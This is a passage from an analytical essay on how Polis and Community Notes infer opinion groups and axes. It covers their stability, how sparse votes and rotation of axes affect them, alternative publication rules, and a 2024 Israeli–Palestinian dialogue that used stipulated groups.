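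These shares are more informative than the variance shares of the Community Notes axes, which add up to 100% by construction. Here the shares are of all the variation in the votes, and if the 98 statements were unrelated, each axis would capture about 1% on average. The 6.2% therefore probably reflects a real pattern. Small and colleagues report that the second axis mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and was largely independent of attitudes to Uber.

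So the map showed a second disagreement, but the two groups were split along the first, and the consensus score depends only on the groups. Suppose that 80% of each group wanted regulation. A statement in favour of regulation would then score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if every opponent of regulation voted against it. If the groups were based on attitudes to regulation instead, it would score close to zero. Arguably, a fifth of the participants shouldn't be able to veto such a statement, but in Polis this depends on the silhouette coefficient, which measures only how neatly the groups separate.

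### Participants and moderators choose the questions

The divide that Polis finds, like the one Community Notes finds, depends on which subjects people vote on, but in Polis the participants write the statements themselves. Each statement adds a column to the table, so a disagreement counts for more if people write more statements about it. Small and colleagues found that duplicate statements become more common as a conversation grows. If one side of a debate submits the same complaint in twenty wordings, the map will stretch in that direction, even though a person's twenty votes tell us little more about them than one would.

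Moderators counteract this by removing duplicates, but their decisions also shape the map. In the Uber conversation, they removed about half of nearly 200 statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The wording of statements also affects the map. The anti-Uber group tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that taxi services could be better. A conversation with more statements like the first would look more divided, even if the same people took part and held the same opinions.

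Small and colleagues also warn that narrow questions produce conversations with too few dimensions, and that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. They base these minimums on experience and don't report how much the groups vary below or above them.

### Most votes are missing

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average participant in the Uber conversation voted on 10.57 of its 197 statements, or about 5%. Such sparse votes can make it hard to see who agrees with whom. In one of the paper's examples, half of the participants approve only of statement 1 and the other half approve only of statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% approval, so the totals don't show that statements 2 and 3 have the same supporters. The program can detect this only from people who voted on at least two of the three statements.

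Few people vote on both statements in any given pair. If the votes in the Uber conversation had been spread randomly across the statements, only about five or six of the nearly 2,000 participants would have voted on both statements in any particular pair. Polis combines evidence from thousands of pairs, so its overall map can be much better than its information about any one of them. But a small group that stands out on only a few statements could easily go unnoticed.

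Halpern and colleagues wanted a method for choosing *k* statements so that whenever at least 1/*k* of the participants all approve of the same statement, at least one of those people approves of something on the final list. They point out that Polis's groups don't guarantee representation in any such rigorous sense. They also proved that a program that decides in advance which statements to ask about may need a number of queries that grows with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements, which is a 26-digit number for 197 statements. This is a worst case built by an adversary, and real opinions are more regular. In practice, a program should use early votes to decide what to ask next.

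Polis has done this since soon after the Uber conversation. A statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to a priority, for which Blair and colleagues give the formula in the program's code:

$$\text{priority}=\Big[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\big(1+8\cdot 2^{-n/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here *a* is the statement's agreement rate, *p* is the share of people who pass on it, *n* is its number of votes so far, and *E* reflects how far a vote on it would move a person from the centre of the map. The last term raises the priority of new statements. A statement with no votes has 81 times the priority of an otherwise identical one with many votes, and this falls to four times after 15 votes.

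Blair and colleagues noticed that Polis's published description defines *E* as the position of an imaginary person whose only vote is to agree with the statement, but its code uses someone whose only vote is to disagree. If 80% agree with a statement and 20% disagree, the average vote is 0.6. Someone who agrees is 0.4 away from the average and someone who disagrees is 1.6 away, so *E* is four times as large in the code as in the description. Through *E*, the map influences which statements people see, and the resulting votes change the map.

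Missing votes also affect the scores directly. A new statement can look like common ground because its opponents haven't seen it. Suppose 190 of 200 trusting people agree with S, and no distrusting person has voted on it yet. With groups based on trust, Polis gives S a score of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.47, well above T's 0.34. If ten distrusting people then vote and two of them agree, the score drops to 0.24.

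### What happens when votes are removed

Blair and colleagues tested Polis's method on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which 2,597 and 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of. Because the surveys have no missing votes, they could rank the candidates by group-informed consensus, delete some of the votes, and check how much the ranking changed. They did this 20 times at each of 19 levels, keeping between 5% and 95% of the votes.

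When they deleted votes at random, Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate once more than half the votes were gone. When they imitated the way Polis chooses statements, the ranking tended to reverse the true order when few votes remained. Two scores of their own, which don't rely on one fixed set of groups, stayed much more accurate. They note that the typical public Polis data set contains only 15.5% of the possible votes, a level at which Polis's ranking did badly.

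But the elections had only 16 and 12 candidates, so a voter who keeps 15% of their votes has about two left. Blair and colleagues say their version of Polis drops everyone with fewer than seven votes. If so, about 15 of the 2,597 voters would remain in the 2002 data and about two of the 2,836 in the 2007 data. The seven-vote rule could explain much of the collapse. In a real Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, participants cast a similar share of the possible votes, but there were 54 statements, so they voted on between eight and nine on average. The experiment shows that Polis's method can fail when votes are scarce, but probably exaggerates how badly the method fails in practice.

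The result from the full 2007 data, with no votes missing, may be more troubling. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval and supporters from across the spectrum. Both of Blair and colleagues' scores ranked him first, but Polis's score ranked him 11th out of 12. Blair and colleagues attribute his low rank to the particular set of groups. This may happen because the votes for a candidate also help form the groups. A popular candidate who splits the voters nearly in half strongly affects the map, so one group may consist mostly of people who rejected him. That group's low approval rate then sharply lowers his score.

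On three smaller data sets, with between 60 and 82 voters, Polis's method was closer to the alternatives. The data sets differ in much more than size, so this doesn't show that the method works better with fewer people.

### The order in which people arrive

Early participants don't see later statements unless they come back, and Polis fills in the average vote on each statement they missed. Suppose the first 40 statements in a conversation are about Uber and the next 40 are about regulation. Someone who fiercely opposes regulation but leaves after the first 40 will look neutral on it. The groups may then partly separate people who came early from people who came late.

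The groups also depend on the order of votes because each update starts from the previous result, and k-means can settle on different groups from different starting points. Two conversations could therefore end with the same votes but different groups. Polis Community's *API Reference*, the manual for a library that imitates parts of Polis, lists several ways of choosing the starting centres.

Blair and colleagues found evidence of this while checking their code on the BG2050 conversation, which had 371 statements. Using Polis's original groups, they reproduced its scores almost perfectly. They then regrouped the participants from the final table of votes, following Polis's method as closely as they could. The new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.773 with the original, so roughly one in nine pairs of statements changed order. At least one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale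 from 0 to 1.

If a statement had equal support in every group, going from two groups to five would lower its score by at most 0.33, which is too little to explain that largest change. At least one statement must therefore have had quite different support in different groups, and its score depended on how the program drew the boundaries. Blair and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the way Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, although small differences between the two programs could have contributed.

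Using more groups also gives errors more chances to affect a statement's score. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, scored statements by their lowest agreement rate in any group. They worried that a wrong estimate for one small subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main conflict, so they also accepted statements that did well under a version of the Community Notes model. Polis's score, the product of the groups' agreement rates, has the same weakness in a milder form, since estimating one rate at half its true value halves the score.

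The evidence on Polis's stability thus consists of one experiment on election surveys, one accidental comparison on a real conversation, and its developers' experience. Nobody appears to have tested stability across many public conversations by repeatedly leaving out some participants or statements and counting how often two people who shared a group still do, at least not in published work. The data already exist, and a program could run the test in an afternoon. Until somebody does this, it's hard to know whether BG2050 was typical.

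### Community Notes before and after March 2022

Community Notes doesn't form groups, but its axis can change as people rate more notes. The best opportunity to study such a change came when Birdwatch, as the programme was then called, replaced its 84% rule with the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. They fitted the one-axis model separately to each period, using 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters for the first and 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters for the second. (Some raters were in both.)

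The factors of raters and notes formed two camps in both periods, but the camps were less distinct after the change. Bertani and colleagues compared the periods using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of two distributions that fall below the same point. The distance was 0.128 for raters and 0.142 for notes, both highly significant. Raters' leniency and the note intercepts did not change significantly.

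They also fitted the model to each month and calculated a bimodality coefficient, which is 1 for two sharp spikes, 0.33 for a bell curve and about 0.555 for a flat distribution. The coefficient fell gradually from March 2022 onwards. When they kept only raters active in both periods, the distances shrank to 0.090 and 0.073 but remained significant, so new arrivals don't explain the whole change. Bertani and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the new rule, which was explained in a banner in the rating form.

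Their other analysis doesn't use the axis. They drew a network in which a positive link means that one contributor usually liked another's notes, and a negative link means the opposite. They then looked for the division into two camps that left the fewest links out of place, such as negative links within a camp. An alignment score compares the number of misplaced links with the number in networks whose signs they had shuffled. A score of 1 means two perfectly opposed camps, and 0 means no more order than expected by chance.

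| | Before the change | After the change | After, only contributors present before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of links that are negative | 32.0% | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Alignment with two camps | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |

People thus disagreed more often, but less of the disagreement was between two camps. More disagreement along a second divide would produce this pattern, and would make a single axis a poorer summary than before the change. Pickier rating would also produce this pattern. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors, who need a rating record before they may write notes, can build one easily by rejecting notes for obvious flaws.

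They also asked outsiders to judge 80 randomly chosen notes from each period. On a scale from −100 to 100, the later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155), so it is too weak to support their suggestion that the new algorithm improved the notes.

### Why separately fitted axes need alignment

Factors from two fits should not be compared directly, because their signs are arbitrary and the same axis can come out reversed. The scale can also change, since doubling every rater's factor and halving every note's factor leaves the predictions the same. Only the penalties and the amount of data determine how far from zero people end up. Before comparing two fits, one should therefore flip and stretch one of the axes until people who appear in both have positions as similar as possible. With two axes, one also has to rotate the map.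 Bertani and colleagues describe no such step. Polis Community's library, which imitates Polis, does allow for flipped axes when guessing the centres of groups.

Alignment matters because the distance between two distributions can be large even if nothing has changed, and it can be zero even if everything has changed. In the invented cases below, raters start in two camps at −1 and +1. The camps are the same size in every row except the first. The last column shows how closely individual raters' old and new positions match.

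| What changes between the two fits | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Correlation of old and new positions, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| The signs flip, with camps of 60% and 40% | 0.2 | 1 |
| The scale shrinks, so the camps are at −0.8 and +0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A fifth of each camp changes sides | 0 | 0.6 |
| The axis switches from left–right to an unrelated divide over trust | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, nobody has changed their mind and the axis means the same as before, but the distance is larger than the 0.128 that Bertani and colleagues found. In the last two, the distance is zero because the camps are as large and as far apart as before, although they contain different people. The bimodality coefficient is 1 in every row, so it can't detect any of these changes.

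Flipping or stretching the axis doesn't affect the coefficient, so neither can explain its monthly decline. But the penalties could, because they pull people with few ratings towards zero. Bertani and colleagues report that the number of raters before filtering doubled from 6,155 to 12,813. Their networks draw on 91,006 ratings before the change and 101,394 after it, so the average rater probably contributed only about half as many. That would make the two camps look less distinct even if nobody's opinions had softened. The effect may be smaller in the fit itself, which excluded people with fewer than ten ratings. One could check by using the same number of ratings from every rater in both periods.

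### Did people move, or did the axis turn?

Even a perfectly aligned comparison doesn't show by itself whether people moved along an axis or the axis changed meaning. In the last row of the table, left-wing people who trust institutions might have been next to left-wing people who don't, and afterwards they are next to right-wing people who do. Half of all raters appear to have changed sides relative to the other half, but only the mix of notes has changed, and they would still rate any given note as they did before. But if a fifth of each camp really changes sides, those people now rate the same kinds of notes differently.

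If people have moved closer together, the bridging algorithm still requires agreement across the same divide, but more notes may get through because the divide has narrowed. If the axis has turned, the algorithm no longer requires agreement across that divide.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four days before Birdwatch switched to the bridging algorithm. In Andreou and Sirivianos's map of Community Notes, notes on Ukraine divide raters about as much along the second axis as along the first. A wave of notes about the war could have made the camps on a single axis less distinct and the network less clearly split in two, even if Birdwatch had kept its old rule. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that other events may have influenced their results, but they didn't look at topics.

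X's public data would allow a better test. Researchers could compare how the same people rated notes on the same subjects, such as elections, before and after the change. If their ratings became less partisan within each subject, the raters' own positions moved. If the ratings within subjects stayed the same and only the overall axis changed, the mix of subjects is the likelier cause. Researchers could also fit a two-axis model to both periods together, giving each rater a separate position for each period and using ratings of older notes to link the two.

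Such a test would still miss some changes. If every rater lost the same amount of trust in institutions, their positions relative to one another would stay the same, and the change could appear in the model's estimates for the notes instead. Gamba and colleagues showed that the zero point of an axis is ambiguous within a single fit, and it is also ambiguous from one year to the next. To detect a shift that everyone shares, researchers would need an outside measure, such as a yearly survey of raters' trust that repeats the same questions.

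## Can the model be given more axes?

Fitting a second axis takes only a few hours of computing, but X would have to decide separately how many axes to estimate and how much agreement to require before publishing a note. Tests on hidden ratings can help X choose the number of axes, since that choice is about prediction. The agreement requirement depends on who should be able to block a note, which predictive accuracy can't settle. As the agency note showed, a second axis can make no difference to publication if X still uses the intercept alone.

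### The axes can turn without changing a prediction

With two axes, the prediction for rater *u* and note *n* is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_{u1}f_{n1} + f_{u2}f_{n2}$$

Now turn the whole map by an angle θ, so that every rater and every note gets new positions:

$$f'_1 = f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta, \qquad f'_2 = -f_1\sin\theta + f_2\cos\theta$$

If we multiply a rater's new positions by a note's new positions and add the products, the cross terms cancel, and since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the original sum remains. The penalties also stay the same, because they depend on $f_1^2+f_2^2$, the squared distance from the centre, which doesn't change when we turn the map. All angles therefore fit the program's criteria equally well, and where the axes end up depends on its random starting values. With one axis, the only similar change is swapping the two ends, which doesn't matter because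 X's rules treat both ends alike.

The angle of the axes does matter for any publication rule that refers to them separately. In the two-axis model, the agency note was at 0 on the left–right axis and 0.5 on the trust axis. Suppose X applied its cap to each axis, blocking any note 0.5 or more from zero on either one. The agency note would fail. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would put the same note at 0.35 on both, and it would pass, although the ratings and predictions would be unchanged.

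Rotating the axes also changes who counts as an opponent. One of the new axes runs from right-wing trusting people to left-wing distrusting people. Left-wing trusting people and right-wing distrusting people are at zero on it, so a rule that requires support from both ends of that axis no longer requires any from left-wing trusting people.

One solution is to choose the angle by a fixed convention, as Andreou and Sirivianos do when they point the first axis in the direction where the notes spread most widely. But a different mix of notes can change that direction. The first axis accounted for 57.4% of the spread in the June 2026 data and 53.8% in the smaller July release. At exactly 50%, no direction would stand out. If a surge of notes about a war rotated the axes, some notes could gain or lose publication even though their own raters hadn't changed their minds.

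X could instead anchor the axes to a reference group of raters. It already has code that does something similar for one axis. A function in *mf base scorer*, a file that X's scoring models share, selects ratings for an initial fit by keeping notes that got at least 75% of their ratings, and at least five ratings, from one chosen group of users. A two-axis version could rotate each new fit until the reference raters were as close as possible to their previous positions. That would keep the axes steady, but somebody would have to choose the reference raters.

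A rule can also avoid mentioning the axes. A cap on a note's distance from the centre, $\sqrt{f_{n1}^2+f_{n2}^2}$, gives the same answer at every angle. So does a score based on the least sympathetic rater. Among all possible raters at distance *d* from the centre, and leaving out the global and rater intercepts, the lowest prediction is

$$i_n - d\sqrt{f_{n1}^2+f_{n2}^2}$$

With *d* = 1, the agency note scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the unclear note 0.5 and the plain note 0.7. This score separates the agency note from the unclear note, which the intercept can't do. The score still depends on where the centre is, and Gamba and colleagues showed that ratings alone don't determine the centre.

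### Four publication rules

The choice of rule is easiest to compare using the four equal groups from the earlier example. Suppose that a platform treats 60% approval as enough. It could apply that threshold in at least four ways:

- The *intercept rule* requires 60% on average across the four groups, which is what the two-axis intercept measures in this example.
- The *both-axes rule* requires 60% from the left, the right, trusting people and distrusting people.
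- The *either-axis rule* requires 60% from both left and right, or 60% from both trusting and distrusting people.
- The *every-region rule* requires 60% from each of the four groups separately.

The table applies these rules to the agency note, the plain note and four new notes. The statistics note cites official crime figures. Most people on the left and right approve of it, but most people who are distrusting don't.

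| Note | Left, trusting | Left, distrusting | Right, trusting | Right, distrusting | Intercept | Both axes | Either axis | Every region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | no | no | no | no |
| Statistics | 95% | 35% | 95% | 35% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Partisan | 95% | 95% | 35% | 35% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mixed | 100% | 65% | 65% | 30% | yes | no | no | no |
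| One group objects | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Plain | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The either-axis rule accepts the statistics note because left and right agree about it, but it also accepts the partisan note because trusting and distrusting people agree about that one. Nearly two thirds of the right reject the partisan note, so the platform would give up the requirement that Community Notes is best known for. The intercept rule accepts the partisan note too, because an intercept is an average and strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. X's cap on the factor is meant to stop extreme cases of this.

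With equal groups and the same threshold, a rule that accepts agreement on either axis can't publish any note that the intercept rule rejects. If two halves of the raters each give a note at least 60%, their average is also at least 60%. So the either-axis rule wouldn't publish the many notes with low intercepts that unite left and right but divide people by trust. Andreou and Sirivianos describe agreement on either axis as looser than the present rule and agreement on both as stricter, which is right if the present rule means agreement between left and right.

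To publish the agency note, a platform would have to go further and treat agreement between trusting people on the left and right as sufficient. By the same rule, it would also have to publish a note attacking the agency that distrusting people on the left and right all like, even though the two notes contradict each other.

The both-axes and every-region rules differ when only one group objects to a note. In the table, right-wing distrusting people rate one note at only 30%. The right as a whole still rates it at 60%, as do distrusting people as a whole, because the other group in each half rates it high enough to raise the combined figure.

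The two-axis model also underestimates this objection. It adds an effect of politics to an effect of trust but has no term for the combination, so it predicts 45% from that group instead of 30%. If left-wing trusting and right-wing distrusting people all approved of a note and everyone else rejected it, the model would give the note an intercept of 0.5 and put it at zero on both axes, like the unclear note. A third axis could capture the pattern. Without one, a platform that wants support from every group has to look at each group's actual ratings rather than the model's predictions.

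Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes several entries in the table. One new axis compares left-wing trusting people with right-wing distrusting people, and the other compares right-wing trusting people with left-wing distrusting people. The either-axis rule now accepts the mixed note, because both groups on the second axis give it 65%, and rejects the statistics note, which gets 95% from one group and 35% from the other on both axes. The both-axes rule no longer accepts the note that one group objects to. X would need to choose an angle before adopting either rule.

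The every-region rule gives small groups the strongest protection because each group can veto any note. In the population with groups of 40, 10, 10 and 40, a group with a tenth of the raters would have that veto. A minority could use it to block a note that smears them, as the Oversight Board would want, but a few committed activists could also use it to keep accurate corrections off the site. The both-axes rule is a reasonable compromise when the aim is agreement across every major divide, though it would reduce the share of notes that X publishes, which is already only about a tenth. Nobody appears to have counted how many real notes would pass each rule, even though X's public ratings would allow at least a rough estimate.

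### Each extra divide doubles the number of groups

The model's need for data grows slowly, because each new axis adds one number per rater and one per note. A rule that requires support in every region needs far more data, because each two-sided divide doubles the number of regions. With *k* divides there are $2^k$ regions, so if the platform wants at least five raters in each, a note needs at least $5 \times 2^k$ ratings.

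Even that assumes the raters are spread perfectly evenly across the regions. If they arrive at random from equally large groups, some regions take longer to fill. The last column shows roughly how many ratings a note then needs for a 90% chance of having five raters in every region.

| Two-sided divides | Regions | Minimum ratings | Ratings for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
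| 2 | 4 | 20 | 38 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 87 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 192 |

In the filtered June 2026 data of Andreou and Sirivianos, the median note had 37 ratings, so more than half of the notes would have too few for three divides even if the ratings were spread perfectly evenly. Two divides look feasible because about two thirds of the notes meet the minimum of 20 ratings, but a typical note has barely enough when the spread is left to chance. Only 24% had 100 ratings or more.

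These figures are optimistic in two ways. Publication brings a note more ratings, so many published notes had fewer when X had to decide whether to publish them. The groups are also unlikely to be equal in size. If one group supplies a tenth of a note's raters, the note needs 50 ratings to get an average of five from that group, and more if the group's members avoid notes on the subject.

The both-axes rule needs much less data because each rater counts on every axis. Ten people could supply five raters on each side of any number of axes. But those ten might be five left-wing trusting people and five right-wing distrusting people, which would leave the platform with no ratings from left-wing distrusting or right-wing trusting people. The platform could use the model's predictions for the missing groups instead of waiting for their ratings, but this assumes that the effects of politics and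 trust simply add together.

Waiting for ratings also delays notes, and a correction does little good after most people have seen the post. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), criticism of slow notes led X to announce a pilot of a scoring method in November 2025. The new method is probably the Gaussian Model mentioned earlier, which also uses a single axis.

### Separate lines for regions, groups and topics

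X has responded to differences between raters by fitting the one-axis model several times to different sets of ratings. Its Core model covers notes rated mostly by users in places where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States, and uses only those users' ratings. Its Expansion models extend scoring to places where the programme started more recently, which X calls "Expansion areas".

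Group models are narrower because each fits an axis to one set of users, whom X groups by region, country or language. A mid-2026 copy of *mf_group_scorer.py* provides for 14 numbered group models, one of which X reserves for trials, and one more outside that series. A group model scores a note only if a member of the group wrote it and at least 80% of its ratings come from the group.

The default settings for these models look much like the main model's, with a threshold of 0.40 for the intercept and 0.5 for the factor. Two further settings seem, from their names, to require a minimum of net helpful ratings from whichever side has fewer raters. A group model can determine whether X publishes a note, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that no group model had determined the outcome for any of the 149 published notes in Greek script.

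Topic models divide the notes by subject instead. When X introduced them in March 2024, it explained that narrower models represent viewpoints better on some topics. According to Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024), X draws up a short list of seed terms for each topic, such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo". If the notes on a post contain terms from only one list, the post and all its notes go to that topic. Posts that match several topics or none remain unassigned at this stage.

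X then removes the seed terms from the posts it has labelled and trains a classifier on the remaining words. The classifier assigns some of the unlabelled posts to topics and leaves those it is unsure about unassigned. It can also remove a post from a topic if the post matched a seed term by accident. In February 2025, X raised the confidence required for removal from 0.85 to 0.99 so that more posts with seed terms stay in their topics.

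The Oversight Board's technical expert had worried that the program might learn an axis of soccer fandom and use it for politics. That axis is the right one for posts about Messi and Ronaldo, and a topic model can learn it without affecting notes about anything else.

When topic models launched, they could only block notes. A note could not become "helpful" if it had an intercept below 0.25 or a factor more than 0.5 from zero in its topic model, even if it passed in the other models. In effect, X had adopted a limited form of the both-axes rule, in which a note had to pass on a general line and, if it belonged to a topic, also on that topic's line. The intercept threshold on the topic line was lower than the usual 0.40.

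If X had a topic model for vaccines, that model could learn an axis of trust and block the agency note even when most of the note's raters were trusting. But a topic model can change a note's status only if at least five raters on each side of the topic's axis have rated the note. A 2026 copy of *mf_topic_scorer.py* still contains this minimum. If 60 trusting people and four distrusting people rated the agency note, the topic model couldn't block it. The safeguard is therefore missing when the raters are most lopsided, which is when the general intercept is furthest off.

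Dividing the ratings by topic also leaves fewer for each topic. X found that topic models worked best without the Core model's filter on raters, which removed too many ratings.

Both code files store a "factor 1" for each note and have no place for a second factor. A note can have at most one group model and one topic model, and X reconciles the results of all its models into a single status. So a note can have positions on several lines, but each comes from a separate fit.

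### What separate lines can and cannot represent

Separate lines work well when people divide differently on different subjects. A left-wing, trusting rater can be next to left-wing, distrusting people on an elections line and next to right-wing, trusting people on a vaccine line. A single general axis can't represent both facts. For some topics, one line of their own may be nearly enough. In the map by Andreou and Sirivianos, notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza form two clusters that differ on both axes. A diagonal line between the clusters would capture much of that disagreement.

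A topic line has the same weakness as the general one when a single topic contains two divides. For example, a note might quote official figures on the cost of immigration. Some people will reject it because of their politics and others because they distrust the agency that produced the figures. An immigration model has only one axis, which will mostly follow whichever divide is more common among immigration notes. A post that belongs equally to two topics still gets at most one topic line. Most subjects may have no topic line, because X has to define the topics in advance.

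Fitting each topic separately also ignores what a person's ratings on other topics reveal about their views. Suppose someone has rated 40 notes on guns and elections and two on vaccines. A vaccine model would place that person using only two ratings, while a two-axis model can use all 42. The other 40 can be informative, as shown by the test in which positions learned from eight other topics improved predictions on COVID and Ukraine. A two-axis model is therefore likely to need fewer ratings per topic, though with X's separate lines, a bad fit on one topic doesn't distort the others.

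The group models have a similar limitation. They can learn that German and Brazilian raters divide along different lines, but they can't score a note that gets half its ratings from each country. Only the other models can score that note, and they have to give every rater a single position.

### More weight for attentive raters

Some of the noise in note intercepts comes from careless raters, and a second axis does nothing about them. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, keep one axis and instead estimate how much each person's ratings depend on the quality of the note:

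$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

The new number $\rho_u$ can't be negative. X's model is the special case in which it equals 1 for everybody. Someone who presses buttons at random has a $\rho_u$ near zero, so the quality of a note makes little difference to that person's predicted rating, and the rating has little effect on the estimated quality. If $d_u$ is what remains of a rating after subtracting the rater's leniency and the product of the factors, and λ is the penalty, then with everything else held fixed the best-fitting note intercept is

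$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u \rho_u d_u}{\sum_u \rho_u^2 + \lambda}$$

Suppose six attentive raters with $\rho_u = 1$ each leave a remainder of +0.3, and four careless raters with $\rho_u = 0.1$ each leave −0.2. With no penalty, X's model takes the plain average and gives the note an intercept of 0.10. The new model gives it 0.28.

The new model subtracts the effect of ideology before estimating how informative each rater is. Giving more weight to consistent raters would be simpler, but it would favor partisans who approve of every note from one side, because they are extremely predictable even though they ignore quality.

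Goyal and colleagues tested the new model on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. When they split the data in half, raters' sensitivity to quality was stable across the halves. On notes with many ratings, the model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's model. When they added simulated attacks to the real data, coordinated raters shifted the scores of targeted notes much less with the new model. In artificial data with known answers, the estimated sensitivity distinguished good raters from bad ones with an AUC above 0.94.

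Needing 25–40% fewer ratings would help with the shortage of raters described above. But real notes have no agreed measure of quality, so Goyal and colleagues measure efficiency by how quickly an estimate approaches the value it would reach with a very large number of ratings. If a missing axis makes that value wrong, a more efficient model reaches the wrong value with fewer ratings.

They considered adding axes but decided against it for their main model, arguing that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in Congress and that extra axes might fit noise because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes. Neither argument is strong here. Aldrich and his colleagues showed that parties can make votes on many issues look one-dimensional. And 1% of 365,000 notes would be 3,650 ratings, which is plenty for estimating two positions. The risk of fitting noise depends on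 the number of ratings per estimated value, not on the share of notes rated. The second axis also improved predictions of hidden ratings in the 2026 data, which is more direct evidence that it isn't noise.

Goyal and colleagues nevertheless built their method to work with any number of axes. Its advantages remained when they repeated their tests of prediction and efficiency with two axes.

Combining the two changes would probably be safer than changing the weights alone. Suppose that most notes on a platform either cite official sources or attack them, and that raters who trust those sources outnumber those who distrust them nine to one on every note. A left–right axis can't explain this split, so the estimated quality of the notes follows the trusting majority. The distrusting raters' ratings run against that estimate, so they appear to ignore quality and their $\rho_u$ falls to zero. The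 agency note's intercept then rises from 0.9 to 1, as if they had never rated it. If the model also had a trust axis, it could attribute their ratings to distrust, and there would be no reason to ignore them.

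## Can the groups be defined in advance, or avoided?

A platform can name the divides it wants to bridge instead of estimating more axes. It publishes a list of groups, asks people which ones they belong to, and requires approval from each group. Anyone can read the list and object to it, for example by arguing that it should cover religion as well as party. This is harder when the sides are positions on an unlabelled axis.

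Groups defined in advance also stay the same when the data change. The agency note's intercept was 0.9 or 0.5 depending on what else people were rating. If the platform had defined its two groups as trusting and distrusting people, and scored each note by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, the agency note would have scored zero whatever the mix of raters, because no distrusting rater approved of it.

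According to Ovadya and Thorburn, every bridging system needs a relation model, a formal picture of how people relate to one another. It can be a network of who follows or replies to whom, or a space in which people with similar opinions are close together. The designer has to decide whether to sort people into separate groups or place them along a continuous line, and which divides matter. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest judging the result by two standards from measurement theory, reliability (whether it gives similar values in similar conditions) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure).

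Groups defined in advance are reliable, because rerunning the program doesn't move anyone to the other side, but they may not be valid for the disagreement being studied. A list of Democrats and Republicans, for example, doesn't show who is on which side of a dispute between people who trust public health agencies and people who don't.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya and colleagues describe a wartime project that used both stipulated and inferred sides. They worked from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. The organisers chose three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They worried that a split into Israelis and Palestinians would marginalise the third group, whose members may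 not fully identify with either side.

The choice of groups can change which statements count as common ground. Suppose 50 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza and 10 Palestinian citizens of Israel vote on a statement, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second agree. If the organisers treat them all as one side, 83% of that side agrees, but if they treat them as two sides, the lower agreement rate is 50%.

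Around 100 people first took part in separate dialogues, one for each group. Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to start without any encouraging results from the others, and the organisers thought the more powerful side should do this. Each group discussed its values, its hopes for the future and its "red lines", meaning actions that might end the dialogue. Some red lines matched across the two largest groups. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they themselves would not talk about deporting Palestinians.

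Around 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. They wrote short answers to questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so a program estimated the missing votes.

The organisers then calculated the two bridging scores mentioned earlier. One was max-min agreement, a statement's lowest agreement rate across the groups. The other came from the Community Notes model, with agreement coded as 1 and disagreement as −1. The organisers looked for statements with a factor close to 0 and an intercept close to 2. A statement with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 1.2 is 0.8 away from that target. If its factor were 0.6, the distance would be 1, the same as for a statement with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 1.0.

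A statement could advance on either score. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then merged overlapping ideas and drafted a short list of collective statements. Language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed the list. Finally, the participants voted on every statement on it, so no votes had to be estimated, and the organisers counted agreement separately in the three stipulated groups. The inferred axis could therefore help a statement advance, but the final result depended on agreement within the stipulated groups.

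| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest agreement in any group | Rank in its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% | 2 |
| International fund for a long-term solution | World leaders | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | World leaders | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% | 5 |
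| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% | 5 |

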